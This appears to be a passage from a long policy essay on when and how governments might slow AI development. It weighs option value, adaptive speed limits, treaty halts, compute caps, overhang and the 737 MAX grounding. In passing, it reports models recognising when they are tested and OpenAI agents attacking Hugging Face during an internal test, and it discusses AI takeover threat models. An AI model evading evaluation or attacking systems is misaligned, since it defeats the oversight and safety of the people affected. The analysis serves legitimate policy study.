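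Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD chapter discusses the argument that governments should postpone action on climate change because the science is improving and they can't recover money once they spend it. Warming is irreversible too, and it continues while they wait.

There is little evidence on how large option value is in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

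### Speed limits that change with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask how a regulator should control a firm that can expand gradually. A manufacturer, for example, can sell ten printers before it sells ten thousand, whereas clearing a forest is a single decision.

In their model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. In each period the firm decides how far to scale the technology up, and can't scale it back down later. Society gains more from a good technology at a larger scale and loses more from a bad one. People learn by doing, because a larger scale reveals more about the effects, and by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear.

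The firm also prefers good technologies to bad ones, but it is less cautious than society. It may keep an outsized share of the gains or suffer only part of the harm. It may also know more than the regulator, and the regulator can't tell how much more. The regulator may impose caps, taxes or payments.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which works as follows:

1. The regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology in each period if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information.
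2. It makes that scale the cap for the period.
3. The firm may do anything below the cap without paying a charge, but may not exceed it.
4. The regulator adjusts later caps as evidence arrives.

For the printer, the cap might be 100 machines in the first year. It could rise to 1,000 in the second year if inspectors found no misuse, and otherwise stay at 100. A pause is the special case in which the cap doesn't rise.

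Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy in their model gives society a better result in the worst case, whatever the firm knows and however incautious it is. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than by controlling the technology directly, so no policy can guarantee a better result than direct control. A firm that always expands to the cap produces that same result. A firm that stays below the cap must have a reason, such as private bad news or a wish to see what happens next. Since the firm is less cautious than society, any reason strong enough to slow it down would also justify slowing down from society's point of view.

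They also prove that, among policies with the guarantee, this is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. For example, a regulator that paid the firm for approaching the cap would later do better by withdrawing the payments, because they discourage a firm with bad news from stopping early. This matters because governments often can't bind their successors.

The guarantee does not ensure safety. The regulator needs a reasonable starting estimate of how likely the technology is to be bad, and must be able to measure its scale and enforce the cap. The model also includes only one firm and no foreign competitor. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should decide.

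Changing the rules as evidence arrives may have its own drawback, since firms must plan without knowing what the next rule will be. Gans (2024) cites research in which patenting of medical implants fell 35% after a possible extension of manufacturers' legal liability.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model can also let a bad technology become good over time, as governments pass laws or researchers develop safeguards. They assume that this doesn't happen faster at a larger scale, because harms are harder to mitigate once a technology has spread. Waiting then allows time for both learning and protection, and an adaptive speed limit still gives the best guarantee.

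Suppose nobody can study the printer, but engineers are working on general safeguards that have some chance of making it harmless if it is dangerous. With the earlier numbers, waiting is better than selling now if that chance is more than one in three. The engineers don't need to know whether a danger exists or exactly what it is, but somebody must have grounds for thinking the chance is that high. If waiting brought neither information nor protection, the model would give no reason to slow the technology, though it might still give a reason to limit its scale.

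### When only use reveals the harm

Economists disagree about how quickly society should adopt AI partly because they make different assumptions about learning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society can learn about the risks over time. The best policy in their model is to adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Quartz reports that Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favour a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

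Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the best pace of adoption depends heavily on how regulators learn about harms. If they learn from real use, delaying adoption also delays the learning. Faster adoption is then generally better, because harms appear sooner and people can respond. Economic Policy's summary of his work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives the example of whether AI will replace workers, which is hard to judge before companies use it. The argument is much weaker if people can't withdraw or repair the technology afterwards.

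In the printer example, suppose only use can reveal whether the printer is dangerous. The government could sell it to a tenth of the laboratories first, for a first-period benefit of 1, and to the rest later if nothing went wrong. If the possible loss were also a tenth as large, this trial would be worth 1 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 10 = 39. But if one misused printer could start a pandemic, the trial would risk the whole loss.

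| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Sell to everyone now | 30 |
| Wait for a study that reveals any danger | 40 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 20 |
| Sell to a tenth first, with a tenth of the possible loss | 39 |
| Sell to a tenth first, with the whole possible loss | 21 |

Acemoglu and Lensman's advice and Gans's can therefore both be right about different harms. AI's effect on jobs is hard to learn without using AI, and companies can introduce it gradually. Before a company releases a model, testers can measure how much it helps someone make a biological weapon, so it makes sense to wait for the result. Loss of control is harder to test for, because a trial of an AI capable of taking over might itself cause the catastrophe. Weaker systems can provide some evidence, but researchers disagree about how much of it would apply to stronger ones.

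### A large danger and no plan

That difficulty is central to the case for a complete halt. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that nobody should build superintelligence, because building it with anything like present techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) reports hearing from people who also feared the worst but considered slowing AI futile, because everyone would probably just die a few years later.

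*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty to stop development until a safe method exists. Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute as Soares, think finding one could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join.

The treaty would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Developers would need approval and monitoring for anything between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but owners of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

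Governments would also ban research that makes AI more capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need fewer than 10²² after a little over four years, and its developer could train it without permission.

They argue for such a long halt because, they say, researchers will have only one chance to get alignment right. Today's systems are too weak to take over, so researchers can correct their mistakes. A sufficiently capable system could take over if it tried, and people could not recover from that. A method tested only on weaker systems would therefore have to work the first time on a much stronger one.

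Scher and colleagues also consider a shorter pause in which AIs do most of the alignment research, as in Plan A. They accept that this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be unable to solve the problem and more capable ones may be too dangerous to use. They also oppose delaying a halt, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Once a dangerous system exists, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

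The treaty contains detailed steps for maintaining a halt but no plan for mitigating the risk. It suggests lifting the restrictions when, among other things, alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, but it doesn't explain how researchers would meet these conditions.

### Why people disagree about a halt

The dispute depends on the size of the risk, whether research can make progress during a halt, and whether the halt can last. The earlier survival test shows how much the size of the risk matters. The table assumes that a halt lasts 30 years and that research halves the risk in that time. It uses the earlier rates of about 0.16% a year for extinction from other causes and about 0.8% a year for deaths in the world today.

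| Risk if people build it now | Chance of survival if they build it now | After the halt, counting only extinction | After the halt, counting ordinary deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 91% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 59% |
| 90% | 10% | 52% | 43% |

At a risk of 90%, the halt is clearly better on both measures. At 10%, it slightly improves humanity's chance of survival but greatly reduces the chance that someone alive today survives. The last column overstates the chances of people alive today, because they will age during the 30 years. If 2.5% of them died each year, the halt would improve their chances only in the bottom row.

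Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% risk of extinction is unacceptable, and point out that governments require far lower risks from nuclear power. Either that argument or the lack of public consent could justify refusing permission to build superintelligence. But neither shows that a 30-year halt would make people more likely to survive.

The halt's benefit also depends on research, because the halt would lower the chance of survival in every row if researchers made no progress. Scher and colleagues say that alignment research has made little progress so far. This is a good reason to doubt that researchers will solve the problem in the next few years, but it also makes extra decades less likely to be enough. Their argument works if progress is slow but real. The treaty might slow progress further, since researchers could study existing models but train only fairly small new ones. This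 resembles the situation Belrose warned about, although the existing models are now much more capable than in 2023.

The last disagreement is about whether a halt can be maintained. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that another developer would catch up within a couple of years if both the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere. Grace quotes a similar view from Yudkowsky in 2022, that restraint by all the powerful developers would only delay the deadline unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped completely everywhere.

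Yudkowsky and people who call delay futile agree that partial restraint achieves little, but they disagree about whether the world is capable of anything stronger. If a worldwide halt had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only about a 21% chance of lasting 30 years. Scher and colleagues (2026) concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and propose starting with measures that build trust and openness between countries.

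Whether a halt lasts may depend on how dangerous governments believe AI to be. Grace illustrates this with a game for two players, each of whom can build AI at a cost of 1. A player who builds alone takes 10 from the other, but if anyone builds, there is some chance that everyone loses 10 instead. At a 50% chance of disaster, each player does best by copying the other, so a mutual halt can hold if each expects the other not to build. Both players would build if the chance were below 45%, and neither would build if it were above 90%. The payoffs are invented, but the game shows why two governments that both believed the risk was very high might need little enforcement to maintain a halt.

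### Grace's case for buying time

Grace argues that people who fear AI should consider slowing the development of powerful AI systems, "at least while the degree of their apocalyptic tendencies is ambiguous". She tentatively concludes that slowing some AI research is probably a good idea, but she mainly argues that people had dismissed the idea too quickly.

She thinks that even a year or two of delay would be valuable. Safety research and policy work would continue. Relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Eight billion people would also have another year to do something useful, and a tiny fraction of that effort could make a difference.

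None of these benefits depends on a detailed plan. But relations between countries can also get worse during a slowdown, and the public can lose interest. Random change is attractive mainly to someone who expects disaster otherwise. Grace makes the point in that context, so it supports a slowdown much less if the risk is small.

Grace also argues that slowing a technology is not radical and need not be brief. Safety and ethical concerns have held back nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. She adds that regulators don't need to understand a technology in detail to slow it, since clumsy rules often do so. That is probably true, but clumsy rules may also slow safety research, in which case Christiano's objection applies. Her definition of slowing also includes more selective measures, such as moving people to safer projects or halting one kind of work until researchers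 are confident that it is safe.

One of her examples shows how harmful caution can be. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s until the 2000s, while infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many of those people an earlier vaccine would have saved.

### Precaution and the evidence dilemma

The precautionary principle is the best-known general argument for acting before the evidence is complete. In 2023, more than a thousand researchers and executives signed a letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Gans, writing for Business & Finance, says the signatories were applying this principle and that no noticeable pause followed.

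Versions of the precautionary principle differ greatly. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment says that uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This allows early action but doesn't specify how much. A stricter version forbids an activity until someone shows that it is safe.

The standard objection, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has developed at length, is that the strict version of the precautionary principle can forbid every option. It would prohibit a government from allowing the DNA printer, because someone might use it to start a pandemic, and also from banning it, because the ban might delay a vaccine that would stop one. People avoid the contradiction only by ignoring the dangers on one side.

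Limiting the principle to extinction helps, since most of the benefits people lose by waiting matter less than avoiding extinction. But it doesn't fully solve the problem if advanced AI might also prevent extinction from other causes. People then have to compare the probability that AI causes extinction with the probability that it prevents it, a comparison the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

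Koh and Sanguanmoo judge the 2023 letter premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. They wrote this in June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A precaution can also be reasonable even if the harm never occurs, as buying fire insurance is in a year without a fire.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the policymaker's problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. According to Collingridge's dilemma, control also becomes harder during the wait. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and its advisers included nominees from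 over 30 countries. The report takes no position on which mistake is worse and makes no policy recommendations.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggested that early-warning systems might reduce the dilemma. Some of these systems trigger protective measures when new evidence of a risk appears, and others require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. Several companies took a similar approach in 2025, releasing new models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

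But Bengio and colleagues warn that such tests have become less reliable, because models more often recognise when someone is testing them. Governments can also collect more evidence without slowing AI development. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that they require leading developers to be more open and to report information useful for safety research.

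### Which slowdowns need no identified risk

Option value supports a short delay before an irreversible step if a specific study is likely to detect any danger and has a known end date. The study takes the place of a mitigation plan, and its result can serve as the resume condition. A government could hold back the DNA printer for a year while such a study ran, without knowing whether the printer was dangerous, but continued uncertainty alone wouldn't justify a second year.

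The argument for speed limits supports gradual expansion, with caps that rise or stay fixed depending on the evidence. This is most useful when the harm grows with the scale of the technology and can be seen in early use. If the first use could cause the whole catastrophe, the cap has to apply before that use, and the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

None of these arguments supports delaying a technology whose harms are reversible and appear only in use. They also don't support slowing every technology because one might be dangerous, or stopping a technology indefinitely because nobody has proved it safe. An indefinite stop may never end, and while it lasts people go without the technology's benefits.

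A halt of several decades needs a much stronger case than uncertainty provides. People who propose one must show that the risk is probably very large, that useful research can continue, and that the halt can last. Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know enough about the size of the risk to justify stopping, so they aren't really arguing for acting on an unclear risk. Someone who puts the danger at 10% and has no reason to expect research to reduce it can still support tests, reporting and gradual expansion.

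## Choosing what to slow, and for how long, when rivals continue

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that a slowdown applies everywhere, but real rules usually bind only some developers. If one government bars sales of the DNA printer for a year so that engineers can finish the screening software, a company abroad may start selling printers that have none. Laboratories would then get more dangerous printers with no delay.

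A justified slowdown can fail because the work moves to less careful developers. It can also fail through overhang, where unused inputs build up and lead to a jump later. And it can outlast the front-runner's lead, the time a rival would need to catch up if the front-runner stopped.

### When the work moves elsewhere

People often object that slowing AI in one place would displace its development to another. Grace relays Scott Alexander's version, in which a campaign by safety researchers would mostly slow the United States, and the outcome would then depend on how competent developers elsewhere were.

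No government has held back its AI companies long enough to show where development would move, so the evidence is limited to estimates and models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) puts Chinese companies four to eight months behind American ones, but estimates that they would need about a year to catch up if the Americans stopped. Much of their progress comes from training on the output of American models and using methods that Americans discovered, so a halt would leave them with less to copy. The one-year estimate is about twice the six months that Scher and colleagues allowed.

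The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, built a model around the longer estimate. In it, a follower that starts six months behind gets 81% of its early progress from the leader and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan chose the settings to reproduce the AI Futures Project's figures, so the model doesn't confirm them. But it does show how much they depend on China having less computing power, since a follower with as much as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

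In the same model, some rules slow the leader mainly near the end of the race, when its systems are most dangerous. The follower keeps racing and can then catch up, building equally capable systems. These rules reduced the chance that the leader would cause a catastrophe but raised the overall chance of one.

Companies within one country compete in a similar way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each gain from arriving first but bear only part of the danger they add. When they race in the model, AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human experts in 18 months. A shared rule on how much of their computing power goes to research would extend this to 69 months. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, and in the model it doesn't slow the race.

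Rules that cover every serious developer reduce displacement most. Where that is impossible, a government can still regulate what people buy. If every printer sold in the country must have screening, a company gains nothing in that market by moving its factory abroad. For AI, the AI Futures Project emphasises security. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterwards. Slowing development while rapidly improving security could widen the American lead. The project adds that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it, which assumes that officials would notice in time.

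### When inputs build up

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (Calero, 2026) describes how overhang would build up during a six-month ban on large training runs. Manufacturers would keep improving chips, and researchers would keep finding more efficient methods. When the ban ended, the same money would buy a more capable model than before, and the better return would attract more investment. Progress would then be faster for a while than it would have been without the ban.

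The size of this effect is uncertain. *Cruxes for overhang* compares two extremes: after a four-month pause, a company might progress at its old rate and stay four months behind where it would have been, or it might catch up to the path it would have followed anyway. The essay places the truth somewhere in between. This matters because the two main complaints about pausing partly conflict. If companies catch up completely, a pause gains little lasting time, but the leader also keeps most of its lead, provided that no rival does anything decisive in the meantime. If they don't catch up at all, the leader loses ground but the delay lasts.

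The record of other technologies is somewhat reassuring. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for similar jumps in technologies that depend heavily on one input, as AI depends on chips. In an online discussion of the study, a defender of its conclusions calls overhang uncommon. Land speed records showed a partial, temporary overhang. The US navy may have shown something similar between the world wars, but the other great powers' navies did not. However, AI attracts far more effort and money than land speed records, which few people have ever worked on.

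*Against "argument from overhang risk"* gives a reason to expect only a small jump after a pause. Progress in AI has several bottlenecks, and a pause would affect more than one of them. A sharp jump is more likely if the pause holds back a single input while the others continue at full speed. A reader replied that chips would keep improving. If each generation were four times as good as the last, and three appeared during a three-year pause, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing afterwards. That is probably too high, since Nvidia's recent generations have come about two years apart, which would make the increase roughly eightfold. Calero adds that a slowdown of several years would reduce demand for chips and so slow their improvement, although he isn't confident about this.

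A third paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), estimates how much of the time gained by a pause could be lost to overhang. In its model, computing power doubles every six months, whether or not companies use it for research. If a company pauses for 12 months and then resumes at full effort, it reaches the final level of AI only 5.2 months late. Even if safety research achieved nothing during the pause, the chance of catastrophe would fall by almost five percentage points, because the company would progress faster afterwards and spend less time with its most dangerous systems. But Gan assumes that each advance is equally dangerous however quickly it happens, which people who worry about overhang usually doubt.

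The simplest way to reduce the jump is to lift the limit gradually. Calero would rather have the limit rise slowly throughout the dangerous period than have a complete stop followed by complete freedom. This lets developers use some of the improved chips and methods as they arrive. It also helps enforcement, because a large overhang makes the forbidden level easier to reach and increases the reward for cheating. Davidson's proposal to freeze the supply of chips addresses the cause more directly, but Calero considers restrictions on chip factories too costly and too poorly targeted.

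### When the lead runs out

The AI Futures Project estimates that a country slowing down alone has about a year to spare. It expects an international agreement to provide years and potentially decades.

Gan's work on agreements suggests that overhang would limit this too. Suppose two countries, a leader and a follower, stop AI development while their data centres keep growing. If the follower secretly resumes, its extra computing power lets it catch up with the leader sooner than it could have at the start. In the example, catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 after two years. The leader then has less time to discover the breach and respond, so deterring a breach takes more inspection. After about 19 months, the burden of inspection would exceed the countries' gains from the agreement.

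Halving the cost of inspection extends this to about 32 months. Joint safety research that each country can verify extends it to about 26 months, because it makes cooperation more valuable. Doubling the cost of inspection makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. Gan assumed the value each country places on winning, so these figures are not forecasts. But the main stop in Plan A lasts five years, and inspection would have to become much cheaper or faster for it to survive in this model. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports building the ability to stop, but treats international feasibility as one of the hardest questions.

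### Matching the instrument to the danger

The choice of what to slow affects all three problems. A measure that closely fits the identified risk lets more harmless work continue, so fewer people have a reason to evade it.

| Instrument | When it fits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on one activity | Inspectors can recognise the dangerous activity | Other ways to reach the same result |
| Delay in deployment | The harm comes from customers' use | Accidents and misuse inside the developer's own systems |
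| Limit on computing power for internal research | The danger grows with the speed of improvement | Research that companies label as something else |
| Halt to a whole field | People can't separate the dangerous work from the rest | Developers outside the halt |

Delaying deployment suits the DNA printer because the danger begins when customers receive it. Such a delay would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because the attack happened during a test inside the company. Of the four options, a ban on one activity fits the risk most closely when people can define the activity. A halt to all of biology would stop dangerous printers, but it would also stop vaccine research and the work of the screening engineers.

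Calero applies similar reasoning to AI. He distinguishes between the use of finished models, the training of new ones, research inside AI companies, and the data centres and chips that support them all. Governments can cap, tax or regulate each, and he wants them to act where the danger arises. A cap suits a harm that may appear suddenly once AI passes some level, while a tax suits one that grows gradually, because the most valuable uses can continue. But as AI becomes more profitable, companies become more willing to pay the tax, so it restrains them less.

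He objects to three blunt instruments on these grounds:

- **A flat tax on AI output.** Loss of control and catastrophic misuse depend mainly on how capable the best models are, and this tax falls on how much people use any model. It would also tax tools that help workers as heavily as systems that replace them.
- **A ban on new data centres.** It would restrict ordinary use as much as research. It would also hold back specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and poses little danger.
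- **A six-month pause in training.** It would provide time now, when Calero thinks time is less useful, and none later.

The objection to a six-month pause depends on what Calero calls a critical window, the range of abilities just below the dangerous level, where researchers can study something close to the real danger and use capable AI to help them. He would judge a slowdown by how much useful time it adds in that window. A short pause that ends before the window only delays it, and developers may then pass through it faster because of overhang. This is a good argument against a pause with no planned work, but it is weaker when a known task, such as finishing the screening software, needs exactly those six months.

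Calero himself mainly proposes limiting the computing power used for research. Each company would have a hard cap on its annual use and pay a tax that rises as it approaches the cap. A separate cap on single training runs would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one very large model. He wants to cover all research because the final training run uses only about a tenth of a company's research computing, though that figure comes mainly from one company in one year. A company would get a higher cap if it had an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that it can manage faster progress. To slow job losses, he would tax the use of more capable systems more heavily, but only if evidence shows that those systems are the ones replacing workers.

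This approach suits a runaway process of AI improving AI better than any of the blunter measures. It suits biological misuse less well, since testing a model and withholding it until safeguards work would target that danger directly. It would also be hard to enforce. A company could evade it by splitting into several firms or recording research as work for customers. Auditors could only check this roughly, by comparing the company's total computing power with what its customers use. A cap that binds only the leaders would help other companies catch up. Companies could also avoid the tax on use by running free models on their own computers.

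Calero isn't sure that slowing AI will ever be desirable. He accepts that a complete pause could be right if the harm would arrive abruptly or without warning, if preparation would take too long for a gradual approach, or if research near the danger turned out to be little more useful than research done earlier.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

*How to pace the US frontier* offers four ways for the American government to slow its own companies.

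| Option | Example | A weakness the project admits |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves outside customers | Companies may prepare training data for later |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak |
| Older models for research | Companies may use an AI for AI research only nine months after its training ends | Auditors must decide which activity counts as research |
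| Limit on risk | Each company may add less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | Assessors may be wrong or come under pressure |

The project would begin with the easiest option and move towards the limit on risk, choosing only one of the two options in between. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable, a problem that also affects Calero's cap. The project's rule on safety research avoids this problem by requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used computing power meant for safety research to improve its models would then be paying to help its competitors.

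The project thinks a limit on risk would be best if regulators could run it well, because companies could meet it by making their systems safer instead of slowing down. But its example limit is extremely permissive. American aviation regulators allow a catastrophic failure of an aircraft at most once in a billion flight hours, while the AI limit would allow a 1% chance each month of something far worse. The project bases this figure on what the United States might achieve alone. In its illustration, assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% at full speed, and at about 40% with the limits in place and the country still ahead of China. Spread over the whole period and three companies, the 40% averages roughly 1% a month. The project warns that even this might be extremely difficult to achieve during such rapid progress.

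### Promising both safety and speed

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks what a regulator could honestly guarantee under such rules. One guarantee would cap the danger in any month. The other would ensure that no stage of development arrives more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake.

Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much protection safety research produces. If the research is productive, a short delay makes AI much safer. If it is unproductive, staying below the danger cap could require a delay of years, and the regulator would have to break one promise to keep the other. Nobody has measured how productive the research is, and the regulator must make the promises before finding out.

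The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts at nearly everything. The calculation has five steps:

1. With no safety research at all, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous each month as the cap allows.
2. Safety research must therefore halve the danger about 5.8 times, since 2^5.8 is roughly 57.
3. If a company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months at the assumed productivity. The whole task would take about 17.2 months (slightly more than 5.8 × 2.9, because both figures are rounded).
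4. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the second promise allows 12 more, so 30 months are available.
5. The lowest productivity at which both promises could hold, as a share of the assumed value, is:

17.2 months / 30 months ≈ 0.57

At half the assumed productivity, the task would take more than 34 months. The regulator could not then keep both promises through any pause, tax or timetable. It would have to accept more danger or more delay, or find a better way to do safety research.

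Reaching 0.57 isn't enough to make the promises safe, because the calculation leaves no computing power for building the AI. Gan therefore constructs a schedule, called learn-then-replay, that includes both safety research and building the AI. For the first 12 months, the company stops improving its AI and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development path exactly a year late.

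Growing computing power makes this possible. At full speed, the company would have spent half its computing power on making AI more capable. After a year it has four times as much, so the same research takes only an eighth of it. The other seven-eighths can go to safety research while development proceeds. The method turns overhang into an advantage only if somebody prevents the company from using the extra computing power to go faster.

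Learn-then-replay keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed with the assumed productivity. Gan does not prove whether any other schedule would work when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the assumed value.

Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and would receive nothing for the first 30 months. The loss is this small because computing power grows so quickly that the first two years provide only about 7% of the five-year total. If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, the loss would be 43%. Better evidence would reduce the loss that the guarantee requires. A regulator who could rule out productivity below the assumed level could choose a schedule with a loss of only 4.1%, again with a risk of about 8%.

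The danger cap still allows a high total risk. A company that stayed exactly at the cap for all 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe. Learn-then-replay is much safer because the danger stays far below the cap until near the end. A regulator who cares about the total risk should therefore limit it directly.

Gan also compares rules based on the AI Futures Project's options. The table gives the chance of catastrophe under each. Every rule uses a year of delay except the one that only moves computing power from customers to safety research.

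| Rule | Assumed productivity | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 16% | 40% | 60% |
| Pause, with research computing moved to safety | 20% | 40% | 54% |
| More safety research, with no delay | 46% | 60% | 68% |
| Pause, with all computing serving customers | 63% | 67% | 69% |
| Cap on monthly danger | 65% | 96% | More than 99% |
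| Older models for research | 68% | 81% | 87% |

The rules that start safety research early do best, and what companies do during a pause matters more than the pause itself. The cap on monthly danger does badly because a company at full speed doesn't reach the cap until about month 13. It then slows down with a dangerous system already running, and if safety research is weak, it has to keep that system for many months. Learn-then-replay shows that a company could meet the cap in better ways. The row with no delay is relevant to the third of the four conditions because part of the gain comes from doing more safety research, which doesn't require a slowdown.

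All these percentages depend on judgments. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the year of lead, the 75% and the 40%. Other forecasters put the danger of AI far below 75%. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would produce the 40%, and works backwards to find how productive safety research must be. On that basis, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger. Gan also assumes that everything researchers learn from early systems still applies to later ones. If half of it stopped applying, learn-then-replay would need research to be slightly more productive than assumed.

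In this model, the rival is just a fixed 12-month deadline, whatever the leader does. In Gan's work on agreements, where the rival keeps developing, the cap on monthly danger and the rule on older models are the measures that raise the risk for the world as a whole.

### Early or late

The AI Futures Project would prefer to have most of the extra time late, when the danger is greatest and capable AIs can help with safety research. Calero's critical window and Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause before launch are based on the same idea.

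Gan's basic scenario instead favours pausing early. A 12-month pause at the very start, with research computing moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. What researchers learn early makes every later system safer, and waiting is fairly safe while the current system is weak. By about month 17, a pause does more harm than good, because the company already has a very dangerous system and there is little development left to make safer.

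Pausing later is better if research becomes more productive as AI improves and early findings stop applying. If productivity triples over the period and half of early knowledge is lost, the best time to start is month nine. But the advantage is small, since starting then gives a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for starting immediately. In this model, pausing at a slightly wrong time is much better than not pausing.

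"Early" here means once AI can fully automate software engineering, so the result doesn't settle whether to slow down today. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates for that milestone between 2027 and 2030. They are confident that strong limits would be good from then on. Some think imposing them now would clearly help, while others think the effect would be neutral or slightly good.

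Much of the dispute is about politics. People who want to stop soon argue that nobody can halt an industry at a chosen moment, because negotiations take years and companies will resist harder as AI becomes more profitable. AI that can speed up safety research can also help a small group continue forbidden work in secret. In Gan's scenario, half of the gain in ability and three-quarters of the danger come in the last three months of an 18-month race, so a government that waited for clear signs might have only weeks to act.

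People who prefer to wait reply that an early pause could use up public support, because voters might conclude that the warnings were false if nothing alarming happened. They add that job losses or a serious accident might later create the support that is missing now. Both claims are guesses about public opinion, and either could be right. Their stronger argument is that a country would lose its lead by pausing, though this applies mainly to countries that act alone.

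Governments can resolve part of the disagreement by preparing early and imposing strict limits later. The AI Futures Project recommends starting by requiring companies to devote 5–20% of their computing power to published safety research, and placing auditors inside companies before any emergency. These measures would reduce the lead only slightly and would reveal problems in the auditing while mistakes still do little harm. Calero sees a case for starting with weak limits, but also a danger that a government with the power to slow AI will use it when another remedy would work better.

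## Slowdowns in biology and aviation tested against the conditions

Several halts in aviation and biology ended long enough ago to judge, unlike the proposed slowdowns of AI. The four cases below differ widely in how much people knew about the danger when they acted.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia. On 10 March 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people, FlightGlobal reported. In both aircraft, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. A program called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

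China grounded the MAX on 11 March and the European Union on 12 March. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, followed on 13 March. Later that month Boeing presented new software, and the FAA expected a final version within weeks.

The grounding lasted 20 months, partly because the checks exposed more problems. In June 2019, pilots in a simulator found that a rare computer fault could push the nose down in a way that took too long to correct. Engineers redesigned the system so that two computers check each other, and they separated wires that ran too close together. Boeing had said that pilots didn't need simulator training for the MAX, but it reversed itself in January 2020. The plan was therefore incomplete when the grounding began, but engineers could find each remaining problem, fix it and test the fix.

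The condition for resuming flights was unusually precise. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), issued on 18 November, lifted the ban but required airlines to modify each existing aircraft before it flew again, carry out maintenance and retrain their pilots. The FAA had approved Boeing's instructions for the modifications only the day before, according to its *737 MAX Timeline* (2020). AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020) reported that the FAA still had to approve each American airline's new training programme, so passenger flights in the United States didn't resume until 29 December. Regulators elsewhere decided separately, with Europe clearing the aircraft in January 2021 and Chinese airlines flying it again two years later.

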